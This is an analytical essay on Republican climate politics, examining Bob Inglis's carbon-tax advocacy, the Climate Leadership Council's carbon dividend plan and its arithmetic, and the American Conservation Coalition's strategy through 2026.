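- Lindsey Graham, a senator from Inglis's own state, joined John Kerry and Joe Lieberman in 2009 in seeking a deal on climate legislation, as Cama (2026), in *Part of Lindsey Graham’s legacy*, recalls. Graham abandoned the talks in 2010 and won his next two primaries.
- Brian Fitzpatrick of Pennsylvania introduced a carbon tax bill in 2019 and won his next three elections. His suburban district is closely divided, so his party had reason to put up with him.
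- Tim Echols joined Georgia's utility regulator after the 2010 election. Grist's *An ousted energy regulator reflects on Georgia’s new power politics* describes him as a Republican who promoted rooftop solar and electric vehicles, often at odds with his party, while telling students that climate change wasn't his lane. He lost in November 2025 to a Democrat, amid anger over power bills.

None of these politicians did all three things Inglis did: put his name to a carbon tax, keep defending it, and do so in a safe Republican seat where the primary decides the election. We also know about them because they survived. Republicans who considered speaking up and decided against it leave no record, and they are the ones a warning would have deterred.

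Republicans can also lose primaries for opposing clean energy. Castilho (2026), in *Super PAC Targeting Conservatives Against Clean Energy Touts Fifth Republican Primary Win*, reports on a campaign by solar entrepreneurs and venture capitalists against candidates who wanted to hold back their industry. A group that chooses which races to enter can claim wins it didn't cause. But if Republican politicians believe the claim, it may do more than another award for courage to offset the example of Inglis's defeat.

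### Why change is slow, and what Inglis expects

Inglis thinks the main obstacle is tribal. He told The Washington Times that he could see listeners following the economic argument, but when he called for questions, nobody raised a hand. Afterwards, some came up and quietly said they agreed. Some of that agreement may have been politeness. But if many Republicans agree in private and none says so, each will think he is alone. The experiments on party labels found that people's support for a policy changes with what they think others support.

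He also blames the way the left talks about climate. He thinks talk of doom makes action seem pointless, and that progressives keep loading other causes onto a wagon that is already "sinking in the mud". He wishes Gore had chosen a Republican partner, perhaps McCain. Among conservatives, he says, the "aggressive disbelief" of 2010 has given way to a more practical doubt about whether other countries would act. His border charge is meant to address that doubt by giving China a reason to tax its own carbon instead of paying the United States. Polls only partly support his claim that disbelief has faded, since the share of Republicans who see no solid evidence of warming was the same in 2026 as in 2016.

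Inglis's account of how the party will change is less convincing. "Politicians typically follow; they don't lead," he wrote in a January 2026 letter for republicEn. He also wrote that Republicans in Congress who care about climate "were silent" when Trump called it a hoax at the United Nations. On this view, conservative voters have to speak up first. Yet his favourite example of a party changing its mind is the Iraq war. People who berated him in 2010 for opposing Bush's policy there now cheer when Trump attacks it. In that case a leader changed his voters' minds, as Zaller's model would predict, which suggests that one Republican president could do more for Inglis's cause than thousands of club talks.

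In *The Conservative Case For Climate Action*, a 2026 interview with James Banks of EARTHDAY.ORG, Inglis argues that cheaper batteries, solar panels and electric cars will eventually win out on economics, whatever anyone believes about the science, and that policy would only speed this up. He may be right about the technology, but in that case emissions could fall without Republicans accepting his diagnosis or his tax.

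He also expects Republican politics to change. In April 2026 he told Spokane Public Radio that the party's current message would be outdated "pretty soon" (*Conservative Bob Inglis' views about climate change got him voted out*, 2026). He had hoped for a similar change in 2016, when he thought a Trump defeat would let the party reinvent itself, but Trump won. The forecast has been around for a decade, and it is hard to prove wrong because it has no date.

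In the November 2026 midterms, Democrats won both the House and the Senate, the kind of shock Inglis had been waiting for. Grist's *What a historic ‘blue wave’ midterm means for climate action* put energy prices among the most salient issues in many races. Two days after the election, Inglis spoke to Republicans in Lumpkin County, Georgia, and republicEn titled its next monthly report "The Republican Rethink". Defeat gives a party a reason to reconsider, but the members who survive a wave tend to come from safe seats like the one Inglis lost, where the voters they have to fear are in the primary.

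## The Climate Leadership Council's carbon dividend plan

Inglis tried to build grassroots pressure on Republican leaders, while the Climate Leadership Council appealed to the leaders directly. On February 8, 2017, less than three weeks into Donald Trump's first term, it published *The Conservative Case for Carbon Dividends*. James Baker and George Shultz, the paper's best-known authors, had each served as secretary of state and Treasury secretary. Their co-authors included Henry Paulson, George W. Bush's last Treasury secretary, and two economists who had advised Republican presidents, Martin Feldstein and Gregory Mankiw.

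They had a prestige few living Republicans could match, but none of them held office. Baker was 86 and had left government in 1993, and Shultz was 96 and had left in 1989. Ted Halstead, the council's founder, wasn't a Republican statesman. InfluenceWatch's *Climate Leadership Council (CLC)*, a profile from the same conservative watchdog that publishes *Green Watch*, calls him an environmentalist activist and the founder of a centre-left think tank.

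### Four parts, four objections

Halstead (2019) attached the full paper on the plan to his testimony to the House Ways and Means Committee, *The Economic and Business Case for Bipartisan Climate Policy*. The paper's argument requires Republicans to accept very little of the science. Baker, Shultz and their co-authors wrote that the extent of human responsibility for warming "can be questioned", but that the risks were large enough to justify an insurance policy. They hoped to win support for a remedy without first changing anyone's beliefs.

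The first part was a tax on carbon dioxide, starting at $40 a ton and rising steadily. Conservatives often complain that climate policy lets officials decide which technologies to favor. A tax leaves that choice to companies and households, who can each look for the cheapest way to cut their emissions.

The second part was the dividend, with the Social Security Administration paying out all the revenue so that the government couldn't use the tax to grow. The dividend was also supposed to protect the tax from repeal. Shultz and Halstead liked to cite Alaska, which has paid residents a yearly dividend from its oil fund since 1982. Politicians of both parties have found that payment very hard to cut.

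The third part was a border carbon adjustment. It would charge imports and refund the carbon tax to American firms that exported to countries without a comparable carbon price. This was meant for people who ask why Americans should pay while China and India go on polluting.

The fourth part was to repeal regulations that the tax would make unnecessary, starting with the Clean Power Plan, Barack Obama's rule on power plant emissions. The 2017 paper also suggested ending lawsuits against companies over their emissions.

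Conservatives could still fear that a future Congress would keep the tax, spend the money and bring back the regulations. Environmentalists could fear that Congress would repeal the tax a few years after the regulations were gone. Shultz and Halstead thought the dividend would settle both fears, because voters would punish any politician who cut or ended it.

The council expected its tax to cut emissions to about 32 percent below 2005 levels by 2025. It estimated that Obama's policies would have cut them by 18 percent had they stayed in place, and that Trump's would cut them by 14 percent. Some environmental groups still disliked the trade. The Natural Resources Defense Council said a carbon price "can't do the job alone", according to Scientific American's *Republicans Offer to Tax Carbon Emissions*.

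By the same modelling, the tax would have raised fuel prices enough that some Republicans would find it hard to accept whoever proposed it. At $43 a ton, the rate the council assumed for 2021, it would have added about 38 cents to a gallon of gasoline and $96 to a ton of common coal, roughly tripling coal's 2017 price. Senators from coal states such as West Virginia and Wyoming couldn't easily explain that increase as a free-market reform.

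### Where the $2,000 came from

According to the paper, a family of four would receive about $2,000 in the first year. Scientific American reported first-year revenue of about $194 billion, which is not quite consistent with that figure.

The $194 billion appears to come from the Treasury's own tax economists. Horowitz, Cronin and colleagues (2017), in *Treasury OTA Report Says Carbon Tax Would Allow for 'Tax Swap'*, estimated that amount for a tax starting at $49 a ton in 2019. They worked it out at $583 per person, which implies a population of about 333 million and gives a family of four $2,332. But the council proposed $40, and the Treasury economists found that revenue rises roughly in line with the starting rate. So for the council's tax we get:

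$194 billion × 40/49 ≈ $158 billion

$158 billion / 333 million people ≈ $476 a person

4 × $476 ≈ $1,900

The paper's $2,000 is therefore a fair rounding for a $40 tax.

Shultz and Halstead later wrote that the tax would raise approximately $200 billion, which seems to be the gross amount. Americans emitted just under 5 billion tons of carbon dioxide from energy in 2016, and $40 on each ton comes to $199 billion. The Treasury's figure is net revenue. A new tax leaves companies with less for profits and wages, so the government collects less in income and payroll taxes. Official estimators usually subtract about a quarter of such a tax's gross revenue to account for this.

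The claim that the plan was revenue-neutral would not have held if the government had paid out the whole $200 billion, because its other tax receipts would have fallen by roughly $40 billion to $50 billion. It couldn't have recovered that money by taxing the dividends, because the plan made them tax-free. To avoid a larger deficit, it would have had to pay the family $1,900 instead of $2,400.

The council also said that the bottom 70 percent of Americans, about 223 million people, would receive more than they paid. A plan that only moves money around can do this because people use energy so unevenly. Suppose four families emit 10 tons a year each and a fifth, much richer, emits 60. At $40 a ton, the four pay $400 each and the fifth pays $2,400. The total is $4,000, so each family gets $800 back. The four gain $400 each, and the fifth loses $1,600.

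The example leaves out commuters with long drives and families in cold houses, who can be poor and still use a lot of energy. Many of them live in Republican districts. A congressman may still lose many voters by supporting a plan that benefits most Americans. People who lose money under the plan also tend to notice sooner than people who gain.

### The companies and the economists

By 2019 the council had 19 corporate founding members with a combined 2.2 million employees. They included General Motors, Microsoft and AT&T, as well as the oil companies BP, Shell, Total, ConocoPhillips and ExxonMobil. The World Resources Institute was one of four environmental organisations that had also joined, so its favourable forecast for poor households did not come from a neutral party.

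Oil companies had several reasons to prefer this plan to the alternatives. Halstead emphasised certainty, since a company that builds a plant to last 40 years doesn't want the rules to change with every president. The tax would also have raised the price of coal far more than that of natural gas, which the oil majors sell. The original paper also proposed ending climate lawsuits against them, although the council dropped that proposal in September 2019, as Citizens' Climate Lobby's *The Climate Leadership Council's Carbon Dividends Plan* notes.

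Americans for Carbon Dividends, the council's lobbying arm, began work in 2018. Trent Lott, a former Republican Senate majority leader, and John Breaux, a former Democratic senator, led it. ExxonMobil pledged $1 million to promote the plan that October.

This was a small sum for such a company, and the coalition as a whole seems to have spent very little. InfluenceWatch puts the council's 2018 revenue at $1.7 million. Its corporate founders took in about $2 trillion a year, so even if they had provided all the council's money, they would have given about 85 cents per million dollars of sales. The lobbying arm raised money separately, and companies can help by sending their own lobbyists. But a senator deciding how much Exxon cared about a carbon tax could compare the company's effort on the tax with its effort on other bills.

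In the summer of 2021, an ExxonMobil lobbyist said in a video secretly recorded by Greenpeace that the company's support for a carbon tax was a talking point and that he didn't expect such a tax to happen. ExxonMobil's chief executive said the comments didn't represent the company's position. The council suspended ExxonMobil on August 6, 2021, according to the encyclopedia entry *Climate Leadership Council*.

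One lobbyist's remarks don't show what every member thought. But corporate endorsements were supposed to reassure Republicans that business wanted this tax, and the video suggested that a company could endorse it without risking anything because it had no chance of passing. If people believe speakers who take risks, such an endorsement should be less convincing.

The economists, who had less to gain, published a statement in The Wall Street Journal in January 2019 endorsing a rising carbon tax with equal rebates, a border adjustment and fewer regulations. The first signatories included 27 Nobel laureates, all four living former chairs of the Federal Reserve and 15 former chairs of the president's Council of Economic Advisers, eight of whom had served Republican presidents. More than 3,500 economists eventually signed.

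Economists of both parties very rarely agree so widely, and their statement was about the best evidence a Republican could want on whether the plan would cut emissions cheaply. It was less promising as a way to change Republican opinion, because Republicans in the geoengineering survey trusted researchers no more than podcasters. The statement also couldn't ease a congressman's main worry, which was how an opponent would describe his vote.

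### Polls and young conservatives

The council believed that Republicans would like the plan if they heard about it. Polls it cited from 2018 seemed to support this, but their margins were quite different. In one by Hill+Knowlton, Republicans favoured the plan by 23 points. In another that summer, which Yale and George Mason researchers helped to run, Republicans favoured it by 3 to 1.

If a fifth of Republicans had no opinion in each poll, a 23-point lead would mean about 52 percent for and 29 percent against, which is less than 2 to 1. A ratio of 3 to 1 would mean 60 percent for and 20 percent against, a lead of 40 points. Republicans are unlikely to have changed their minds that much in under three months, so differences in wording or sampling probably explain most of the gap.

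Shultz and Halstead also wrote that Democratic voters favoured the plan by 2 to 1, a smaller margin than among Republicans. If that is right, the way the plan was described must have strongly affected the answers, because Democrats usually support carbon pricing far more than Republicans do. Hearing that two Republican secretaries of state backed the plan and that it would repeal many regulations could raise support among Republicans and lower it among Democrats.

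In 2019 the council also publicised a survey by Frank Luntz, a Republican pollster who specialises in finding wording that voters like. That kind of survey can show how popular a plan might be when it is described in the most attractive terms. In an actual campaign, voters would also hear opponents call the plan an "energy tax".

The council changed what it called the charge. The 2017 paper calls it a carbon tax throughout. In his 2019 testimony, Halstead called it a carbon fee, although the economists' statement he attached still used the word "tax".

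Young Conservatives for Carbon Dividends (YCCD), which campaigns for the plan among younger Republicans, went further. YCCD Action's *A Climate Plan That Puts America First* advertises a plan "Developed by President Reagan's Right-Hand Men". It gives the starting price as 2 cents per pound of carbon dioxide, which equals $40 a ton but sounds much smaller. It promises to put American manufacturers first and barely mentions climate risks.

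The page also lists endorsements from people who had worked for Trump. Rex Tillerson, his first secretary of state, had supported a revenue-neutral carbon charge while running ExxonMobil. Kevin Hassett, who chaired Trump's Council of Economic Advisers, had called such a charge a "no-regrets policy". Jim Mattis, his first defence secretary, endorsed the Baker-Shultz plan by name.

The campaign had Reagan's name, Trump's slogan, officials from Trump's first administration and its own young speakers. It covered almost every kind of messenger a Republican might trust, except a Republican leader willing to propose the plan while in office.

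### The rejection

At first the statesmen got the access they wanted. Members of the council met senior White House officials, and Mitt Romney, the Republican presidential nominee in 2012, supported the plan. Halstead told reporters that the plan met all of Trump's criteria.

Within two weeks, House Republican leaders had ruled out the plan. The Washington Times (2017) reported that Speaker Paul Ryan's spokesman and the Ways and Means Committee, which writes tax law, had separately confirmed that no carbon tax would get a hearing in that Congress. Groups opposed to the tax, including Grover Norquist's Americans for Tax Reform, asked to meet Trump's chief economic adviser to argue that it would hurt growth.

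Aparna Mathur, an economist at the conservative American Enterprise Institute, told the newspaper that some Republicans in Congress might privately think a carbon tax was the best policy. But climate wasn't their priority, and they could imagine opponents using the tax against them. If she was right, the council needed to make it politically safe for these members to support the plan, rather than persuade them that it was sound, and retired politicians couldn't protect them in a primary.

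The council's plan also offered Republicans the repeal of Obama's climate regulations in return for a carbon tax, but Trump had promised to repeal them anyway. Feldstein, Mankiw and Halstead saw this problem. In The New York Times, they urged Republicans to "repeal and replace" the regulations, and warned that if the party failed to lead on climate, heavy-handed rules could return once Democrats regained power. This warning was useful to a company planning decades ahead, but less persuasive to a politician who would face voters in 2018 and could already tell them that the regulations were going.

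Mathur thought that Republicans might prefer to use a carbon tax to pay for lower corporate taxes. The revenue could have paid for a large cut, since Horowitz and colleagues estimated that their $49 tax would raise about half as much as the corporate income tax. But in December 2017 Congress cut the corporate rate from 35 to 21 percent without a carbon tax, so carbon tax advocates could no longer offer that trade either.

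No Republican appears to have introduced the Baker-Shultz plan itself in Congress. The closest bill came in November 2018, when three House Democrats and two House Republicans, Brian Fitzpatrick of Pennsylvania and Francis Rooney of Florida, proposed a carbon fee with all the revenue returned to the public. Halstead welcomed the bill as a sign of progress but acknowledged important differences from his own plan.

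The main difference was in the price. The version that Citizens' Climate Lobby compares with the council's plan starts at $15 a ton and rises by $10 a year. The council eventually settled on $40, rising by 5 percent a year, with faster increases if emissions didn't fall enough. Both also rise with inflation. After *t* years, if neither has to speed up, the prices in today's dollars are

bill: 15 + 10*t*

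council: 40 × 1.05^*t*

The bill's carbon price overtakes the council's in the fourth year and reaches $115 after ten years, compared with $65 under the council's plan. So the bill that attracted two Republican sponsors had a lower price at first and a much higher one later. Two sponsors out of more than 230 House Republicans are too few to show which of these features mattered to them, if either did.

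### From dividends to trade

The council published a detailed version of the plan in February 2020. Feldstein had died in 2019, Halstead died in September 2020, and Shultz died in February 2021, before anyone had turned the plan into a bill. A campaign that depends on the standing of a few elderly statesmen has little time to succeed, and the council had no younger Republicans of the same rank to replace them.

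Democrats then controlled Congress and the White House for two years, but they didn't take up the plan either. Their 2022 climate law relied on subsidies. That year the council opened a Center for Climate and Trade, which its *Our History* presents as an expansion of its work on market-based solutions.

The timing made sense. Resources' *New Polling Shows That Americans Support Climate Related Trade Policy* reports that Republican senators offered a bill combining climate and trade policy during the last negotiations over the Democrats' law, and that three related bills followed. One called for the government to measure the emissions from making goods in the United States and abroad, and Congress has since passed language from it. The other two, the Republican Foreign Pollution Fee Act and the Democratic Clean Competition Act, would charge importers.

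Of the plan's four parts, only the border adjustment could attract Republican senators, and it has a different effect without the other three. Suppose an American steelmaker emits one ton of carbon dioxide for each ton of steel and a foreign competitor emits two. Under the 2017 plan, at $40 per ton of carbon dioxide, the American firm would pay $40 per ton of steel and the importer $80. If the law charges only the importer, and only for the extra ton of carbon dioxide, the American firm pays nothing and the importer pays $40. The American firm's advantage is $40 either way, but in the second case it has no new reason to cut its emissions, and there is much less money for dividends.

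The sponsor's text of the Foreign Pollution Fee Act states that nothing in it should be read to "authorize the creation of any carbon tax". Greg Bertelsen, who succeeded Halstead as chief executive, still called the 2025 version "a significant step forward" in the Climate Leadership Council's *Statement on Senator Cassidy’s Foreign Pollution Fee Act of 2025*. The sponsor, Bill Cassidy of Louisiana, had announced the bill's return at a council event.

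The Climate Leadership Council once described its mission as promoting climate solutions "based on the carbon dividends plan", but by August 2026 carbon dividends weren't among the five areas of work listed on its website: electricity infrastructure, border adjustments, critical minerals, data, and investment and exports. The council's *Building the Coalition of a Plurilateral Trade Agreement* (2026) is typical of the newer work. It advises on which countries should join a minerals agreement that the Trump administration was considering, and describes the aim as resisting the Chinese Communist Party's control of supply chains.

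In comments that September, the Climate Leadership Council (2026) asked the government to document how clean American industry already was. It emphasised America's "carbon advantage", meaning that American firms emit less than foreign competitors when they make the same goods. The 2017 paper had also mentioned competitiveness, but it began with the risks of warming and proposed charging Americans for their emissions.

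This may be a sensible adjustment. An import charge could push foreign producers to clean up, and a government that measures emissions carefully will find it easier to tax them later. But the council began by using trusted Republicans to sell a policy the party disliked, and by 2026 it was mostly working on policies the party already had reasons to like, much as the American Conservation Coalition does.

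The Climate Leadership Council did not make dividends its priority again after the Democrats' victory in November 2026. In a piece on its *Publications* page a few days after the election, Bertelsen warned that the winners would be tempted to treat every unfinished deal as one they could rewrite.

### The messengers or the tax

The plan may have failed because Baker and Shultz had no power in Trump's party, or because Republicans would have rejected a new tax from anyone.

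The rejection in 2017 fits the second explanation better than it first appears. Ryan, who had been Romney's running mate, belonged to the part of the party where Baker and Shultz should have had the most influence, not to Trump's circle. Norquist's group dates from the Reagan years. Republican support for carbon pricing had also faded well before Trump ran for president, as Inglis had found. If Jeb Bush had won in 2016, Baker would have had far better access to the White House, but Ryan and Norquist would probably still have rejected the plan.

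Carbon taxes have had trouble with other audiences too. Voters in Washington, a Democratic state, rejected one in 2016 that would have used the revenue to cut other taxes, and another in 2018 that would have spent it on clean energy. Halstead blamed the second defeat on how the money would be used and pointed to Canada, where Justin Trudeau's government planned to give households 90 percent of the revenue. Canada did so for several years. The Conservatives campaigned to "axe the tax" anyway, and in 2025 Trudeau's Liberal successor ended the charge on consumers. The dividend didn't protect the tax in the way the council's theory predicted.

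Trump, however, persuaded Republicans to accept new taxes on imports, in the form of tariffs, after decades in which the party had mostly favoured free trade. The government collected about $195 billion in customs duties in the 2025 fiscal year, more than twice as much as the year before and almost exactly the amount Scientific American had reported for the carbon tax. In November 2025 Trump proposed paying most Americans a tariff "dividend" of at least $2,000 each.

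So a Republican with enough authority could persuade the party to accept a large tax, and offer to return the money, without losing most of his supporters. This favours the first explanation, but prestige wasn't enough; the plan needed an elite cue from the party's leader. Tillerson and Hassett were much closer to power than Baker and had both liked the idea of a carbon price, but they couldn't give that cue on their own.

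Tariffs are an imperfect comparison, because Trump told voters that foreigners would pay them. The government would have collected the carbon tax at American mines, wells and refineries, many of them in Republican states, and even Trump might have struggled to persuade voters to accept that.

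## The American Conservation Coalition

Baker and Shultz were famous but had little following in Trump's party. Benji Backer founded the American Conservation Coalition in 2017 as an unknown first-year college student who was already a committed Republican. He told Resources for the Future, an environmental research institute, that he had volunteered for John McCain's 2008 presidential campaign at age 10, partly because McCain reminded him of his grandfather, a Marine veteran.

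Danielle Franz, who helped Backer start the group, now runs it. *Green group looks to use its clout with Republicans* (Cama, 2025) reports her view that Republicans seemed sceptical about climate because they rarely identified with the people pressing them on it. Conservatives can easily identify with Franz, who writes often about motherhood and outdoor life, according to *Can Conservatives Go Green?* (Plath, 2026). In September 2026 she published "Why I Don't Worry About My Kid's Carbon Footprint", an opinion piece aimed at people who decide against having children because of the climate. It may well win over conservative parents, but it could also leave some of them less worried about emissions.

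Matthew Burgess, the economist who advises the coalition, told Cama that it has credibility among Republicans that republicEn and Citizens' Climate Lobby lack. He pointed to its leaders' conservative views on other subjects, such as faith and health. But those two groups both call for a carbon price and the coalition doesn't, so its credibility may come as much from its policies as from its leaders.

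### Who counts as a member

The coalition had about 5,000 members in 2021, roughly 60,000 at the end of 2024 and 100,000 a year later. In articles from November 2026, Green puts the membership at about 150,000 and Plath at "over 100,000".

The American Conservation Coalition didn't define a member when it announced that it had reached 100,000 of them. It said it had held nearly 500 events in 2025 and that 84 "ambassadors" had recruited for it all year. If all of that year's 40,000 or so new members had joined at events, the events would have averaged about 80 sign-ups each. More likely, many joined online, since the group also recruits through advertising and has a sign-up form on its website. The total probably counts people who have signed up, some of whom may have done nothing since.

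100,000 members is still a large number for the eco-right. Spread evenly over the 435 House districts, they would come to about 230 in each, more than the 200 activists Inglis wanted in each of his 25 target districts. If only one in ten is active, there are about 23 per district.

The coalition's most important members may be those who go to work in Washington. Stephen Perkins, its chief operating officer, told Grist that it is now hard to walk into a congressional office without meeting someone at the front desk who knew the group in college. Inglis and Baker had no comparable network among congressional staff. A junior aide can get the coalition a meeting and perhaps a sympathetic memo, but the member of Congress still decides how to vote.

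### The platform

In April 2020 the coalition published the American Climate Contract, a framework for Republican climate policy. According to the Washington Examiner's *Conservative youth climate group seeks to move beyond Green New Deal*, the contract called for policies that "move toward a goal of global net-zero carbon emissions by 2050". Net zero means people put no more carbon dioxide into the air than they take out. Republican lawmakers had been reluctant to commit to the net-zero goal.

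The American Conservation Coalition's *ACC Releases The American Climate Contract* (2020) listed supporters as different as Students for Trump and the National Wildlife Federation. Two months later, the coalition's *ACC Announces House of Representatives Support for the American Climate Contract* (2020) added some House members to those supporters.

The contract's four policy areas were innovation, infrastructure, storing carbon in nature and working with other countries. It set a goal but proposed no tax or cap that would force anyone to meet it. The group also opposed rejoining the Paris climate agreement, and Grist suggested it might be the only environmental group in the world to do so.

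According to the Rockefeller Foundation, a later platform, the six-point Climate Commitment, called for capitalism and an "America-first approach". By 2025 the coalition's priorities were nuclear power, faster permits and more American energy of every kind, including oil and gas.

Producing more gas can cut emissions or raise them, depending on what the gas replaces. A coal plant emits about 1 ton of carbon dioxide per megawatt-hour of electricity, a gas plant about 0.4 tons and a nuclear plant almost none. If a new gas plant replaces a coal plant, emissions fall by about 0.6 tons per megawatt-hour. If it is built instead of a nuclear plant, emissions are about 0.4 tons higher than they would have been. The coalition often points out that gas from shale has already helped reduce American emissions, but the savings shrink as less coal is left to replace.

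### The hike, the caucus and the cabinet

Republican politicians were hard to reach at first. Perkins recalled that it was tough even to say "climate" or "environment" in conservative spaces. But in 2019 Andrew Wheeler, who ran the Environmental Protection Agency under Trump, signed an agreement with the coalition to involve young people in the agency's programmes. In 2020 Backer and Chris Barnard, now the coalition's president, went hiking in Utah with John Curtis, then a House member. Their conversation gave Curtis the idea for the Conservative Climate Caucus, which he started in 2021 so that House Republicans could discuss climate change among themselves.

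In January 2025 the caucus had more than 80 members, over a third of House Republicans. In October 2026 it had 66, about 30 percent. Grist found that caucus members were more willing than other Republicans to support green technology but generally opposed direct curbs on emissions. A congressman seems to give up little by joining, so the membership figures are better evidence that climate has become an acceptable subject for Republicans than that they have agreed to do anything about it.

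At the August 2023 Republican presidential debate, a member of the coalition asked the candidates how they would calm young people's fears that conservatives don't care about climate change, and they mostly deflected. The coalition invited the candidates to climate town halls, but only Vivek Ramaswamy and Doug Burgum accepted. Ramaswamy had called the "climate change agenda" a hoax at the debate, so a politician's willingness to appear with the coalition is weak evidence that he agrees with it.

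In 2024 the group was a title sponsor of the Republican National Convention. After the election, the American Conservation Coalition (2024) congratulated Trump and promised an "America-First climate strategy". It already knew several of his nominees:

- Chris Wright, the energy secretary and a former oil and gas executive, had spoken at its 2023 summit and hosted a fundraiser for it.
- Burgum, the interior secretary, had held his town hall with Barnard in New Hampshire.
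- Lee Zeldin, the head of the EPA, had received the group's endorsement when he ran for re-election to Congress.

None of these three denies climate change or humans' role in it, and Burgess gives the coalition some credit for that. But the coalition may have befriended Republicans who already accepted the science. In 2021, two years before the town hall, Burgum set a goal as governor of North Dakota of making the state carbon neutral by 2030.

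### The tax-credit campaign

The Democrats' 2022 climate law expanded tax credits for clean energy, and in 2025 Republicans in Congress wanted to cut them to help pay for Trump's budget law. The coalition and Nature Is Nonpartisan, a group Backer launched that January, tried to save the credits. The Daily Climate's *Conservatives confront Trump land trades and climate rollbacks*, a summary of reporting by Grist, calls this "their $2.65 million push" but doesn't name the donors or say how much each group spent.

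A senator could have treated the campaign as ordinary industry lobbying if solar companies funded it, whereas donations from young conservatives would have been some evidence about his voters' views. Businesses did spend money on the same cause. Axios' *Trump-y IRA ad push targets six GOP senators* (2025) reports that Built for America, a business-backed group with Republican ties, bought $1.5 million of advertising in conservative media to defend the credits.

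The campaign mostly failed. The budget law ended the tax credit for electric cars and cut short those for wind and solar, and nearly every member of the Conservative Climate Caucus voted for it. Credits for nuclear and geothermal power lasted longer. The coalition had argued for both technologies, but most Republicans already liked them, so the longer-lasting credits aren't good evidence that the campaign worked.

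### Public lands

Backer had more success in stopping the sale of public land. In June 2025 Senator Mike Lee of Utah tried to use the same budget law to sell up to 3 million acres of federal land in the West. A congressman told Backer about the plan before it became public, and Backer posted a warning with photographs of himself in places that might be sold. The post went viral, and soon the podcaster Joe Rogan and the outdoor companies Patagonia and REI also objected.

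Lee gave up within weeks. Backer told Resources for the Future that the official explanation was a technicality in Senate rules, but that the real reason was opposition from senators of both parties. He is probably right about what finally stopped Lee, because although the rules blocked the first version, Lee withdrew a smaller one after Republican senators from Montana and Idaho came out against it.

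This is the clearest case in which Backer helped defeat a plan backed by powerful Republicans. But he didn't have to change anyone's beliefs, because many Republican hunters, anglers and hikers already cared about these lands and only needed to hear that Congress might sell them. Warnings about carbon emissions have no comparable audience among Republicans.

The Trump administration could also do much without Congress. The Daily Climate reported that the administration planned to transfer 2 million acres along Alaska's Dalton Highway to the state, which would probably open the land to mining and roads. The administration was also shrinking national monuments and reopening land to fossil fuel leasing.

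On July 3, 2025, Trump signed an order creating the Make America Beautiful Again Commission, which Burgum chairs and which Backer had helped shape through Nature Is Nonpartisan. Later that year, Backer conceded that there had "not been a lot of progress on that yet". The Department of the Interior's *President Trump’s Make America Beautiful Again Commission Launches Strategy to Champion Conservation* (2026) sets out five priorities, including access for hunters and the recovery of threatened species. None is about emissions, and one is to cut red tape "driven by climate extremists".

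Backer blames weak incentives. The environment isn't a top-five issue for most Americans, he says, so presidents expect no reward or punishment for how they handle it. Since the land sale, he has put more effort into the Senate, where he helped launch a conservation caucus of four Republicans and four Democrats. WXPR's *Group wants to address conservation in a non-partisan way* (2026) describes its goal as bipartisan work to protect public lands and waters and widen access to them. The first two campaigns Backer planned for Nature Is Nonpartisan were about public lands and clean drinking water. Climate change comes in indirectly, through people's attachment to places they know.

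### Permitting and nuclear power

The coalition's biggest legislative success came on December 3, 2026, when Trump signed the Bipartisan American Affordability and Jobs Act, which speeds up federal approval of projects from solar farms to oil wells. Barnard had signed the Pacific Legal Foundation's *S.5653 Bipartisan American Affordability and Jobs Act (BAAJA) Coalition Letter* (2026), which argued for the bill on grounds of property rights, lower costs and abundant energy and didn't mention climate. Green found that the coalition and its sister organisation had recently spent $300,000 lobbying for this bill and one other.

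According to Contractor's *House Passes Bipartisan Permitting Reform Bill*, agencies usually get 120 days after a review to decide on a project, and opponents get 150 days to bring certain lawsuits. The law also changes licensing procedures for nuclear plants and makes it harder for agencies to revoke permits.

That last provision could protect oil and gas projects or clean energy ones. In KUNC's *New federal permitting law will have environmental consequences in Colorado* (2026), an environmental lawyer said it would lock in approvals even when new science called a project into question. Under Trump, those approvals may mostly be for oil and gas. But his administration has halted offshore wind farms that already had permits, and the provision might have made that harder. Whether the law cuts emissions will depend on what companies build under it. House Democratic leaders complained that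 it doesn't guarantee the administration will approve low-carbon projects.

CBS News' *House passes permitting reform bill that divided Democrats, sending it to Trump* reports that the House voted 249 to 176 for the bill, with 46 Democrats in favour and 11 Republicans against. So about 95 percent of the Republicans who voted supported a bill co-written by Sheldon Whitehouse, the Democratic senator whose name Benegal and Scruggs used in their experiment. Evidently, a prominent Democratic climate advocate's involvement doesn't deter Republicans from supporting a policy they already want.

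Republicans had long wanted faster permitting. Trump ordered faster environmental reviews in his first week as president in January 2017, and House Republicans passed their own permitting bill in 2023. Republican enthusiasm for nuclear power is even older. McCain was promising 45 new reactors by 2030 when Backer, then 10, volunteered for him. In May 2025 Trump signed orders meant to quadruple nuclear capacity by 2050. The coalition can't have given the party these ideas, though it may have helped to keep them on the agenda.

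The coalition is more likely to have influenced the law's section on power lines, which gives federal regulators more authority to approve interstate lines when states hold them up. Many Republicans had resisted this as an intrusion on the states. The coalition had published proposals for transmission reform, but it also had plenty of support from Democrats, who wanted new lines for wind and solar power, and from technology companies, which wanted electricity for data centres.

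### Who moved towards whom

Burgess told Grist that the coalition had been a "resounding success" if judged by how well it helped Republicans engage with climate. He has a good case by that measure, since Republicans who once avoided the word "climate" now hold cabinet posts and attend the group's events. The harshest criticism is that the coalition got this access by dropping demands to limit emissions.

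The coalition and the party agree in 2026, but we can't tell from that which of them moved. To find out, we have to establish their positions at an earlier date and look at the subjects on which they differed.

| Subject | Coalition, 2020–2022 | Coalition, 2025–2026 | Republican leaders, 2025–2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear power, faster permits | For | For | For, as they were before 2017 |
| Top-down limits on emissions | Against | Against | Against |
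| Net zero by 2050 | A global goal | Emissions must fall, with no date given | Not a goal |
| Clean-energy tax credits | Backed parts of the 2022 law, not the whole | Campaigned to keep them | Cut most of them |

The first two rows can't show movement in either direction. They weaken the harsher criticism, though, because the coalition seems never to have demanded binding limits, so it had no such demand to drop.

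The third row gives the critics more support. The evidence for the group's later position is the American Conservation Coalition's *Response to Docket No. DOE-HQ-2025-0207* (2025), a comment on an Energy Department report that dwelt on disagreements among climate scientists. The group praised Wright's department for its openness and agreed with the report that the UN climate panel and the wider public debate had overstated worst-case scenarios. It also told him that "reducing emissions is needed", but gave no target or date. One letter doesn't show that the group had abandoned 2050, but it would probably have mentioned the date if it still cared a great deal about it.

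The coalition and the Republican Party moved apart on tax credits. The coalition hadn't supported the 2022 law as a whole, perhaps because of the law's other provisions, but three years later it was defending the credits against its own party. This suggests that it doesn't simply follow Republican leaders. The coalition lost, so the party didn't move towards its position either.

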